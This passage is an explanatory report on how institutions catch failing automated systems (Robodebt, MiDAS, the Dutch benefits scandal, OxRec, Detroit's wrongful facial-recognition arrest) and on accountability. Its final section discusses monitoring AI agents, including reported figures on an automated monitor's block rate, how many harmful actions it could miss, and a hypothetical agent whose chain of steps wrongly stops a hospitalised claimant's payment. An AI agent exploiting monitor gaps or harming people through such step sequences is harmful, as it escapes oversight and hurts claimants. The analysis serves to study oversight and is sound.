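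Before the trial, the agency has to decide how much worse it is to stop a payment wrongly than to continue one wrongly. If it considers a wrongful stop twice as bad, reviewing recommendations to stop payments is worthwhile as long as more than a third of the overrides are right. If the agency chose this ratio after seeing the results, it could justify whichever arrangement it already preferred.

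## Whether institutions catch failing systems: public-sector cases

Experts who re-decide a sample of claims can show whether caseworkers apply a rule well, but they will miss an unlawful rule if they apply it themselves. In Australia and Michigan, welfare agencies accused people of owing money or of fraud because of a bad rule, and staff who followed it carefully repeated its mistakes. Only a body with authority over the whole system could fix the rule. For each failure, it therefore matters which body fixed it, who discovered the fault, and how many people the system harmed before then.

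### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office had records of their yearly income. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the department divided the yearly income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match the reported income.

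This method is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Her income for the year was A$26,000, so the formula assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She appears to have hidden A$13,000, and an official who checked the calculation would have found no mistake in it.

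Individual review came too late and depended on the recipient. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes the public inquiry's finding that the department did nothing to investigate discrepancies before it demanded explanations. Recipients had to disprove the debt, and because Robodebt went back to the 2010–11 financial year, some would have needed payslips from several years earlier. The inquiry had no doubt that some people paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't prove they didn't owe it.

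The department was warned repeatedly. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging and several inquiries by oversight agencies, none of which ended the scheme. A tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but the department could keep using the formula for everyone else. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the department relied on averaging alone until November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019 and that the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

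Published figures for the harm measure different things. The New Daily reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each. JURIST counts 470,000 wrongful debts, and Information Age counts 526,000 people who received debt notices. The 381,000 figure best measures how many people lost money, but it leaves out those who spent months fighting a demand and never paid.

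The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023, long after the scheme had ended and too late to prevent the failure it explained. Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Better monitoring of the software would not have helped much if the people in charge already had the relevant warning and didn't act on it.

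### MiDAS with and without investigators

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find fraud in unemployment claims. According to Government Technology, a trade magazine, MiDAS decided cases without human backup until 7 August 2015 and reopened claims from as far back as 2007. In other cases the computer flagged suspected fraud and referred the case to an investigator.

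The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the fraud penalties from this period that nobody had appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The numbers of reversals below are calculated from the published percentages.

| How the agency reached the finding | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
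|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The 93% error rate that Crootof and colleagues cite for the automated accusations came from a partial review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The rate was 85% in the completed review, which the agency conducted itself rather than an independent auditor. In most of the cases it reversed, the agency still concluded that people had received more than they were entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud.

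The difference between 85% and 44% doesn't show how much the investigators helped, because the review covered only people who received a penalty, not those whom investigators had cleared. Suppose that 85 of every 100 accusations referred to investigators were false and that investigators upheld all 15 true ones. A reversal rate of 44% would then mean that they had dropped about 73 of the 85 false accusations. But if the computer had referred stronger cases to them, they might have dropped hardly any. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require knowing how many accusations the investigators rejected.

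According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 fraud determinations made with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding relied on averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who worked for the first five weeks of a quarter and then claimed benefits would appear to have been working while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

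Without the averaging cases, the agency would have reversed only about 1,900 findings, or 13% of the total. Most of the wrong findings that remained despite human involvement therefore came from a rule the agency applied, and a more attentive employee who accepted the rule would have reached the same result. Individual review could have prevented some of the others. The agency made about 1,000 of the reversals, or 15%, after it contacted the claimant and obtained new information.

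The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, after 22 months, but compensation took much longer. People whose money the state had taken brought a class action. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the class to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, and in 2022 it allowed them to seek damages (*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2022; State of Michigan, 2022). A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024 (Carr, 2024). The agency's review had covered 49,910 people. Separately from the settlement, the agency promised more than $20.8 million in refunds to residents whose fraud findings it had reversed.

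### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office used algorithms, including a self-learning risk model, to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The algorithms selected suspects and the tax office then pursued them, so people were part of the process. Heikkilä (2022) describes the case of Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six. In 2012 the tax office ordered her to repay benefits going back to 2008, a bill of more than €100,000. She first assumed it was a mistake. The affair lasted nine years for her, during which she suffered from depression and separated from her children's father.

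The scandal affected tens of thousands of families. Some lost their homes because they couldn't pay their rent or mortgage, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe*. A parliamentary inquiry found that algorithms had played a key part, and the Dutch government fell in 2021. DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the data protection authority called the tax office's approach unlawful and discriminatory. The authority also warned that very little had changed since the inquiry.

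The model's effect is hard to separate from that of the officials who used it. A model that selects suspects unfairly does the most damage when officials treat suspicion as proof. A fairer model would have spread the accusations more evenly, but it wouldn't have made an unjustified demand for €100,000 lawful.

| | Who could have stopped it | Who established the fault | How long it lasted | How many people |
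|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The department, ministers or a court | Tribunals in single cases, the Federal Court, then a royal commission | About four years | 381,000 who paid money they didn't owe |
| MiDAS | The agency or its state and federal supervisors | Judges on appeal, state auditors, then the agency's own review | 22 months of automatic decisions | 49,910 with fraud findings, many of them wrong |
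| Childcare benefits | The tax office, ministers or a court | A parliamentary inquiry and the data protection authority | Nine years in Leysner's case | Tens of thousands of families |

### What the appeals already showed

People who complained about their own cases supplied some of the earliest evidence of these faults. In Michigan, a state audit in February 2016 found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The article describes this as a 92% error rate, but the figure covers only findings that were appealed. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all findings could have been lower.

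Even so, the agency could have used the appeals to detect the problem. Judges reversed or modified 41% of all its appealed decisions in the year to September 2016. If fraud findings had been as reliable as the rest, judges would have upheld about 15 of every 25 appealed. If judges upheld only 8%, that number would have been two. Counting the results of the first few dozen fraud appeals would have given the agency good reason to suspend the system while it looked for the cause.

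These figures also bear on Huq's worry that a right of appeal attracts people with no good complaint. If 92% of the people who appealed a fraud finding were right, few appealed without good reason. The weakness of appeals in Michigan was that they resolved only 4,955 of roughly 67,700 fraud findings, or 7%. In April 2016 auditors criticised the agency's notices, and FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them of fraud. Those who did appeal faced a long wait. The backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

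The two state audits came out after the agency had stopped its automatic decisions, when people had already spent time fighting false accusations. The audits documented the damage and put pressure on the agency to repair it, as did local reporters and Sander Levin, a member of Congress who demanded a review of every case.

### An audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the national government spends money and carries out policy, tried to find faults before they caused a scandal. In 2022 it examined nine algorithms in use at nine government organisations. The government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the court had first developed some in consultation with many agencies. Its report, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), explains that the court chose algorithms with large effects and a high risk of irresponsible use,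 covering a mix of types and policy areas.

The Netherlands Court of Audit audited nine government algorithms and found that three met all the basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

| Organisation | Use of the algorithm | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether applicants are medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
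| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Checks whether benefit payments are regular | Met all requirements |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | No check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether foreigners are already registered | No agreement with the supplier on responsibilities |
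| Identity data office | Assesses passport photographs | Could not verify the results itself |
| Enterprise agency | Helps decide on Covid-19 support for businesses | Weak general IT controls |
| Tax office's benefits department | Awards housing benefit | Weak general IT controls |
| Social insurance bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak general IT controls |

The results show that an algorithm can make some decisions automatically and still meet sensible standards. They also show that an audit, unlike a complaint, can identify a problem before anyone has found a victim. The auditors objected that the office couldn't check whether the passport software treated people equally, and they didn't have to prove that it had rejected a person because of her skin colour. The six failures don't mean that six algorithms harmed people, because the court tested the controls around the algorithms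 and didn't re-examine individual cases.

The court could recommend changes but depended on others to make them. The state secretary for digitisation promised immediate action, while the court described the responses of the police and the migration service as particularly worrying. The police continued to use their tool, the Crime Anticipation System, until December 2025, according to Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. They phased it out after their own evaluation, three and a half years after the audit and ten years after the tool was introduced. Gemeente.nu's *Politie stopte met algoritme voor criminaliteitsvoorspelling in buurten* reports that the minister then told parliament that the tool's exact operational value had remained unclear. He added that the police had received no reports of actual discrimination and that officers always needed other information and human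 judgment before they acted. Officers' judgment doesn't resolve the auditors' complaint, because an officer sent to a neighbourhood cannot tell whether the tool sends patrols to some neighbourhoods too often.

The audit also warned that shutting down an algorithm can have drawbacks. After the social insurance bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

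### Two formulas the wrong way round

Complaints are a poor way to find a system's errors when those errors favour the person it assesses. Since 2018 the Dutch probation service has used OxRec, a regression model, to estimate how likely suspects and offenders are to commit another crime. Probation officers include the result in their advice to prosecutors and judges. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate examined the software in 2025 and published its findings in February 2026 as *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*.

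The programmers had swapped the formulas for people in prison and people outside it, and had entered 0.512 instead of 0.571 as the value for drug problems. The inspectors found these errors by comparing the code with the published model. They also found problems in the method. The developers had built the model from data on Swedish prisoners released between 2001 and 2009, and the Dutch version treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, including people who had it.

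The inspectors ran computer simulations with and without the faults. For reoffending in general, 14.4% of the results put a person in a risk category that was too low and 6.7% in one that was too high, so about 21% were wrong. For violent reoffending, about 6% were wrong. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), rounds the 21% up to "approximately a quarter". The simulations ran through possible combinations of answers, so the share among real defendants may have differed. If it was also 21%, the faults affected about 9,000 of the roughly 43,500 assessments a year.

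Probation officers had to complete their own assessment of every case, and they could depart from the tool if they gave reasons. In 2023 and 2024 their judgment agreed with it 78% of the time. They had little chance of noticing the swapped formulas, because the average underestimate was 4.9 percentage points, the average overestimate was 6.2, and officers couldn't see how much weight the software gave to each answer. Their training didn't encourage them to doubt the tool either, and a training podcast told them that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin.

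Defendants had no reason to object if their risk came out too low, and would have struggled to show that it had come out too high. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, published a warning in 2020, but it concerned possible ethnic discrimination from the use of neighbourhood scores. The probation service concluded that there was no discrimination and took no steps to measure it. The software faults went undetected for about seven years, likely in part because nobody with the power to inspect the tool had looked. This was the Inspectorate's first investigation of an algorithm.

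After the report, the probation service announced that it would temporarily stop using OxRec. The Inspectorate had not examined how far the wrong scores changed officers' advice or judges' decisions, so the number of people harmed is unknown. Questions in parliament soon followed, and the state secretary confirmed that the tool had been in use since 2018 (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)*).

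The case also raised the question of which systems the EU AI Act covers. The probation service argued that OxRec is not AI because it doesn't keep learning. The Inspectorate disagreed and classed it as a high-risk system. Most of the requirements will apply to OxRec from August 2030 because it is already in use. The Inspectorate did not count three other risk tools as AI, because people had devised their scoring rules by hand. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, an article in a Dutch law journal, uses OxRec to examine the boundary between traditional statistics and AI. On the Inspectorate's reasoning, Robodebt's method of dividing an income by 26 would not count as AI either, so a regulator with powers only over AI could have no authority over a similar scheme.

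### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam designed a fraud model, Smart Check, to avoid these failures. It was a machine-learning system, trained on past cases, that used 15 pieces of information to select welfare applications for further investigation. The city analysed the model for bias and consulted a council of citizens. *Slimme Check* (Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, 2024) describes the council's input as valuable. According to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it chose applications for investigation better than a staff member could.

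The city then tested these claims in a pilot with real applications. It found that the model was still neither fair nor effective, and it dropped the project. The pilot exposed some applicants to a faulty model, but the city never extended its use to all applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the results in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*.

Smart Check is a useful example because the early evidence was favourable. The city had committed to deciding after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents. If it had relied on its own bias analysis instead, it would probably have introduced the model. The city also disclosed several versions of the model and data on real applicants in response to a public records request. Without that disclosure, outsiders would have had to rely on the city's account of what went wrong.

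Sweden's social insurance agency was already using machine learning to select people for fraud investigations when Lighthouse Reports and a Swedish newspaper reported in November 2024 that the system discriminated. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the data protection authority became involved in June 2025, and the agency suspended the model. The data protection authority had powers the journalists lacked, but it acted only after their report.

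A court can stop a system without measuring how often it errs. In February 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government fraud-detection system, violated the European Convention on Human Rights (DutchNews.nl, *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law*, 2020). The ruling applied to the whole system, so it protected people who had never complained, unlike the Australian tribunal decisions, which cancelled one debt at a time.

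### The systems that nobody hears about

These cases can't show how often institutions succeed, because failures attract more attention than systems an agency quietly abandons. Suppose a country's agencies develop 100 seriously faulty systems, and ten cause scandals. Newspapers would report the same ten scandals whether testing and audits had stopped the other 90 or had stopped only five and left 85 in use unnoticed.

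The known failures are also a skewed sample. Someone who receives a demand for money knows about it and can call a lawyer or a journalist, but people whom the police watch more closely because of a prediction may never find out. Errors in predictive policing are therefore probably less likely to become public than errors in a benefits system. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour* describes a tool that Dutch police had used since 2015 to predict whether individuals would become violent. The police had never evaluated its effectiveness. According to journalists at Follow the Money, people with Antillean, Moroccan or Somali backgrounds consistently received higher scores until mid-2017.

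Audits avoid this problem only if auditors choose systems at random. The Dutch court deliberately chose risky algorithms in 2022, so its result of six failures out of nine doesn't apply to government algorithms in general. Even if it had chosen the nine at random, the true failure rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 30% to 93%.

A complete register would allow random sampling, but the Dutch one is far from complete. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI, and they reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. The court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found only 5% of these, about 22 systems, in the public register. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the reported systems, and the court saw an incentive to classify systems as low-risk. Of the 433 systems,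 167 were still experiments. Agencies are most likely to abandon a system at that stage, so a register that omits experiments will also omit most of the early successes of oversight.

To measure how well institutions catch faults, a government would have to register each system when development begins and keep the entry after the system closes. The police entry for the Crime Anticipation System already gives a start date, an end date and the reason for closure. A more useful entry would also record when the fault began, when someone first complained, when an official with the power to act learned of it, and how many people the system affected in between. Robodebt's entry would show a long delay between the first warning and the decision to stop. OxRec's would show a long delay before anyone found the software faults, followed by a fairly quick response. Inspections would help reduce delays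 in finding faults but do little about delays in acting on warnings.

Researchers can also estimate how many faulty systems remain undiscovered by comparing two independent searches, as biologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. If auditors find 20 faulty systems, journalists find ten, and four appear on both lists, the auditors have found 40% of the journalists' cases. If they found the same share of all faulty systems, there are about 50 in total, and 24 of them are on neither list. But journalists often start from an audit report, so the lists overlap more than they would if the searches were independent, and the estimate is too low. Auditors and journalists are also both likely to miss systems that generate no complaints and appear in no register.

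## Who answers for a wrong decision

Even after auditors or journalists expose a faulty system, the people it harmed need someone to remedy the harm and explain what happened. Critics of individual review fear that a caseworker will be blamed for approving the system's recommendation, although she neither designed the model nor set her own workload. Critics of system-level oversight worry instead that so many bodies will share responsibility that none will have to answer to the people harmed.

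### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on people who had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares these people to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that blaming them protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot stalled the aircraft by pulling its nose up. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Elish doesn't deny that they made a fatal mistake, but Airbus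 already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, and the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation.

Elish studied famous accidents and how the press covered them, so her cases show that a moral crumple zone can form but not how often it does. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display suggested to technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software, and the manufacturer took the blame instead of the technicians. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the same accidents to illustrate the *problem of many hands*. So many programmers and executives had contributed that it was hard to say which of them was responsible.

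### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, someone stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Police arrested Robert Williams for the theft 15 months later, outside his home and in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours, though he was innocent. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, says on its page *Williams v. City of Detroit* that his was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false facial-recognition match. Much of what follows comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which sets out Williams's allegations.

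A detective sent a blurred still from the shop's video to a police analyst, who forwarded it to the Michigan State Police. Their search returned an expired driving-licence photo of Williams, in a report marked in capital letters as not a positive identification. His current licence photo was also on file but did not come up as a likely match. A second detective then put Williams in a photo line-up. The only person who viewed it, a security contractor, picked him. She had seen the thief only on the same video, and a third detective had told her about the match before she viewed the line-up.

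The second detective's request for an arrest warrant didn't mention that she was not an eyewitness. No supervisor from his chain of command was in the office, so a sergeant from the timekeeping section, who had no investigative experience, approved the request. A prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate issued the warrant, both without receiving the video.

At least nine people contributed to the arrest before any officer drove to Williams's house. Quartz reports that DataWorks Plus sold the facial recognition software, which ran algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. The police department had no policy on facial recognition when it requested the search. It would be hard to find anyone involved who meets the tracing condition for meaningful human control, which requires one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for its effects.

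### Blaming the operator

James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, told the city's police board in July 2020 that this was "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Global News' *Facial recognition company vows review after software leads to wrongful arrest* reports that Rank One blamed misuse of its product and promised to "add legal means" to prevent it. Its chief executive objected to police arresting someone on a match alone, though strictly speaking the detective also had a line-up.

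If the complaint is accurate, the detective deserves at least some of the blame, because he chose a witness who had seen nothing and left that out of the warrant request. The complaint also describes another of his cases, in which police arrested Michael Oliver, whose arms were covered in tattoos, even though the man in the video had none.

But the department had given the detective no training in line-ups, warrants or facial recognition, and officers elsewhere have made similar mistakes. The ACLU of Maryland says that in most known wrongful arrests of this kind, police had been warned that a match is only a lead. Dismissing one careless detective in Detroit would not have prevented the arrest that Cranmore (2025) reports in *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*, in which New York police jailed a man for two days after a false match. The jailed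 man said the suspect was eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than he was.

### Cause, liability and explanation

A person is causally responsible for a harm if it would not have happened without her. Several people can meet this test at once, and one person's responsibility is no smaller because others also failed. Williams would probably not have been arrested if the analyst had rejected the blurred picture, or if the magistrate had asked what the witness saw.

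Legal liability determines who must pay or face a penalty. Williams sued the detective for misleading the magistrate, and the city and its police chief over the department's policies and lack of training. He did not sue the state police or the companies. The city's chief lawyer said at the 2020 meeting that "we would be conceding liability", but the settlement four years later states that it is not an admission of liability. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reports that Detroit agreed to pay $300,000. Williams therefore received compensation without a court deciding who was liable.

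The injured person doesn't learn what happened to him from either fact. Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks after the arrest, and according to the complaint nobody apologised or explained why. Williams had found out about the match only because officers showed him the search result during questioning. He held the picture of the thief next to his face, and they realised it wasn't him. They told him they had no authority to release him, and he spent about eight more hours in custody. The timekeeping sergeant had the authority to hold up the warrant request but didn't know enough to see what was wrong with it.

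Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that Williams at first wanted only an apology and a change of policy, but he got neither by asking. His lawsuit took more than three years, but it produced sworn testimony and internal police documents that the ACLU has since published. Few people whose benefits were wrongly stopped could afford to sue for an explanation.

### What the settlement changed

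In September 2019, four months before the arrest, the department restricted facial recognition to violent crimes and home invasions and required colleagues to check each match. The new policy excluded shoplifting cases, but the department did not apply it to existing warrants, so Williams was still arrested.

The settlement agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), commits the department to revised rules on searches and line-ups. Many of these rules address a specific failure in his case.

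| What went wrong | Rule in the settlement |
|---|---|
| The arrest rested on a match and a line-up | Police need additional, independent and reliable evidence |
| The witness had seen only the video and knew about the match | Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a line-up, and officers may not mention a match |
| The detective stood nearby during the line-up | An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect runs it |
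| The warrant request left out the weaknesses of the picture | A report that shows the picture and lists its weaknesses accompanies the request |
| An unqualified sergeant approved the request | Two commanding officers approve it in writing |

The first rule matters most. The ACLU (2024) calls a line-up that follows a match essentially rigged, because the software has already selected someone who looks like the culprit. Craig once guessed that the software used alone would misidentify people 96% of the time. At that rate, 40 of every 1,000 matches would be right. Suppose witnesses picked the suspect in 60% of those, or 24. If they also picked 10% of the 960 innocent suspects, or 96, then 20% of their choices would be right. If the resemblance raised that 10% to 50%, they would pick 480 innocent suspects, and fewer than 5% of their choices would be right, barely more than the 4% of matches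 that were right before the line-up.

The court can enforce the agreement for four years, and the department may not weaken the new protections during that time. Any violation of the facial-recognition rules counts as major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal. That penalty may deter careless detectives, but it could also discourage colleagues from reporting them. It doesn't apply to a commander who completes every form but approves a weak case, because doing so breaks no rule.

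Craig had said that the September 2019 policy would have prevented the arrest if the department had adopted it earlier. But Metro Times reports that police wrongly arrested two other Detroiters under newer policies that forbade arrests based only on a match. The rule requiring independent evidence is stricter, and its effect will depend on whether commanders refuse requests that lack such evidence.

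### Nominal reviewers and nominal audits

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) coin the title term by analogy with greenwashing. The term means describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to make it look safe, without saying what that person does or whether she affects the outcome. They think the law has encouraged this, partly through the GDPR's focus on "solely" automated decisions. The European Commission's withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role.

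*Humanwashing* is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how common the practice is. It recommends asking what effect the human has and what evidence shows it. The timekeeping sergeant would fail that test, though his signature looked the same as a competent supervisor's.

An audit can mean little if it leaves out the part most likely to fail. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The certificate covers the software but not whether pilots can take over in that time, which research suggests people do badly. If the handover fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, and only the pilot is left to blame. A nominal audit can therefore create a moral crumple zone.

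Detroit's new reporting rules have a similar gap. Each week the department must tell the police board how many searches it ran and how many leads they produced. Each year it must evaluate the technology, including the number of investigations the technology assisted and any lawsuits. Neither requirement includes the number of leads that pointed to the wrong person. If 60 of 100 leads were wrong and one of them led to a lawsuit, the department could report the 100 leads and the lawsuit without disclosing the other 59 wrong leads.

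The settlement also required the department to audit past cases. Within 180 days, its Civil Rights Division had to check every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023, and tell the prosecutor about any that lacked independent evidence. The audit is a real test because it examines the evidence in each case, but the department conducts it itself, and the settlement doesn't require anyone to inform the people arrested.

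### What a claimant would get

In the invented benefits agency, suppose the model overlooks a claimant's medical certificate, a caseworker approves its recommendation, and the claimant loses $3,000 over three months. There are several ways to make someone answer for this, and some would help her much more than others.

The agency could name a senior official who answers for the model. McGregor (2018), in *Accountability for Governance Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that accountability should extend to whoever chose to introduce the technology into an organisation's work, because that choice can change how the organisation makes decisions. An official who has to defend the model in public can't easily blame a caseworker, and has a reason to ask for tests before signing off on it. Naming an official does not compensate the claimant, however, and it works only if the official can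 stop the model and someone else can penalise the official. The American rule for brokers required the chief executive to sign a certificate every year, but Knight Capital still failed while subject to that rule.

Liability would give her money for the harm. If the law makes the agency liable for every wrongful stop, she doesn't have to find out whether the model, its data or the caseworker was at fault. The agency pays her and can then argue with the provider about who bears the cost. If she can sue only the provider, she has to prove that the model caused her loss, which is difficult when a human approved the decision. Wilson and colleagues report that citizens' groups saw the burden of proving causation as a huge obstacle even under the withdrawn directive.

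Liability also puts less pressure on the agency than it seems to, because most people never claim compensation. Suppose the agency wrongly stops 600 payments a year and each error costs the recipient $3,000, for a total of $1.8 million. If 7% of recipients claim compensation, matching the share of Michigan's fraud findings that people appealed, the agency pays out $126,000. A repair that halved the errors would save recipients $900,000 a year but save the agency only $63,000 in compensation. The agency would have a much stronger reason to pay for the repair if the law required it to search its logs and compensate everyone affected, whether or not they complained.

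Under a duty to give reasons, she would learn that the model counted her missed appointments and ignored her certificate. She could then send the certificate again. Eric Loomis had no such option, because the workings of his score were a trade secret. But someone can recognise an error and still be unable to correct it, like the officers who questioned Williams.

The claimant can get her payment back quickly only by appealing to someone who has the power to change the result and is free to look at the facts again. McGregor warns that a reviewer may have authority only to look for clear unfairness or discrimination, in which case individual circumstances will rarely affect the outcome. An appeals officer who may ask only whether the caseworker followed the procedure would have to reject this claim, because the caseworker did follow it.

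| | Restores the payment | Compensates for other losses, such as an eviction | Explains the decision | Gives the agency a reason to repair the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named senior official | No | No | In general terms, if questioned in public | Yes, if someone can penalise the official |
| Liability of the agency | Eventually | Yes | Only as far as the case reveals it | Yes, but less if few people claim |
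| Liability of the provider | Eventually, if she can prove the cause | Yes | Only as far as the case reveals it | Indirectly, through the provider |
| Duty to give reasons | No | No | Yes | Little, unless claimants compare their reasons |
| Appeal with power to decide afresh | Yes | Usually not | Often | Little, if the agency settles each case quietly |

For this claimant, the first priority should be reasons for the decision and an appeal, and the agency should keep paying her until the appeals officer decides. Liability can cover what the appeal leaves out. Making a named official answerable helps her least, though it may be what most helps the next person with such a certificate.

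### Evidence from sanctions and remedies

To test whether individual review creates scapegoats, an investigator would need to know whom an organisation disciplined after a failure, what posts they held and whether they could have prevented the error. If organisations mostly punished front-line staff and the replacements made the same errors just as often, that would be strong evidence of scapegoating. If the replacements did much better, the organisation had probably blamed the right people.

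One objection to system-level oversight is that nobody answers for a wrong decision. This should be tested with data on what share of the people harmed had the decision corrected, received compensation or learned the reason, and how long each took. Penalties for officials are a poor substitute for these figures. For example, the Dutch government resigned over the childcare-benefits scandal, but the resignation did not itself compensate any families.

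Both fears can come true in the same case. Detroit's police chief publicly blamed the detective's work, but the city paid the compensation, and the settlement imposed no penalty on the detective or his superiors. Williams waited almost four and a half years after his arrest for that settlement.

Detroit's audit could begin to provide better evidence, since its log must list every arrest that followed a match over six and a half years. For each arrest, the department would have to add whether the charges held up, whom it disciplined, and when it told the arrested person about the match. The log would still leave out people whom police questioned or watched because of a false match but never arrested.

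## Oversight of AI agents that act faster than people can review

Fifteen months passed between the theft in Detroit and the arrest of Robert Williams, which left time for somebody to recheck the evidence. An organisation that uses AI agents may have only seconds to review what an agent does. An agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal through many steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. It can read files, run commands and send messages.

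The invented benefits model makes one recommendation per claim, which a caseworker can compare with the file. Suppose the agency replaces it with an agent told to clear a backlog. The agent files a note that a claimant is in hospital. Two days later it writes to her flat for a new medical certificate, waits the ten days that the rules allow, records that no answer came and stops her payment. A caseworker who saw these steps one at a time would probably approve them all, because the harm comes from the sequence and isn't visible in any single step.

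Risk also grows with the length of a run. If one step in 1,000 is harmful and the steps are independent, 39% of 500-step runs will contain at least one harmful step.

### A billion decisions a month

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its own use of agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform for research and engineering. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000.

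On these averages, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds, which an attentive person could follow. The number of agents makes it impractical for people to approve each decision. If people spent ten seconds on each one, Anthropic would need about 17,000 full-time reviewers, and ten seconds is too short to understand many commands.

A second system analyses what agents have already done. Mint reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most urgent cases, or roughly one in 2,000 of those flagged, reach a human.

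The blocking rate Anthropic reported is weak evidence of how well the first monitor works. Assuming every block was justified, the rate would be the same if the monitor caught 90% of harmful actions in August and missed about 2,400, or if it caught half and missed about 21,000.

### What people do with a permission prompt

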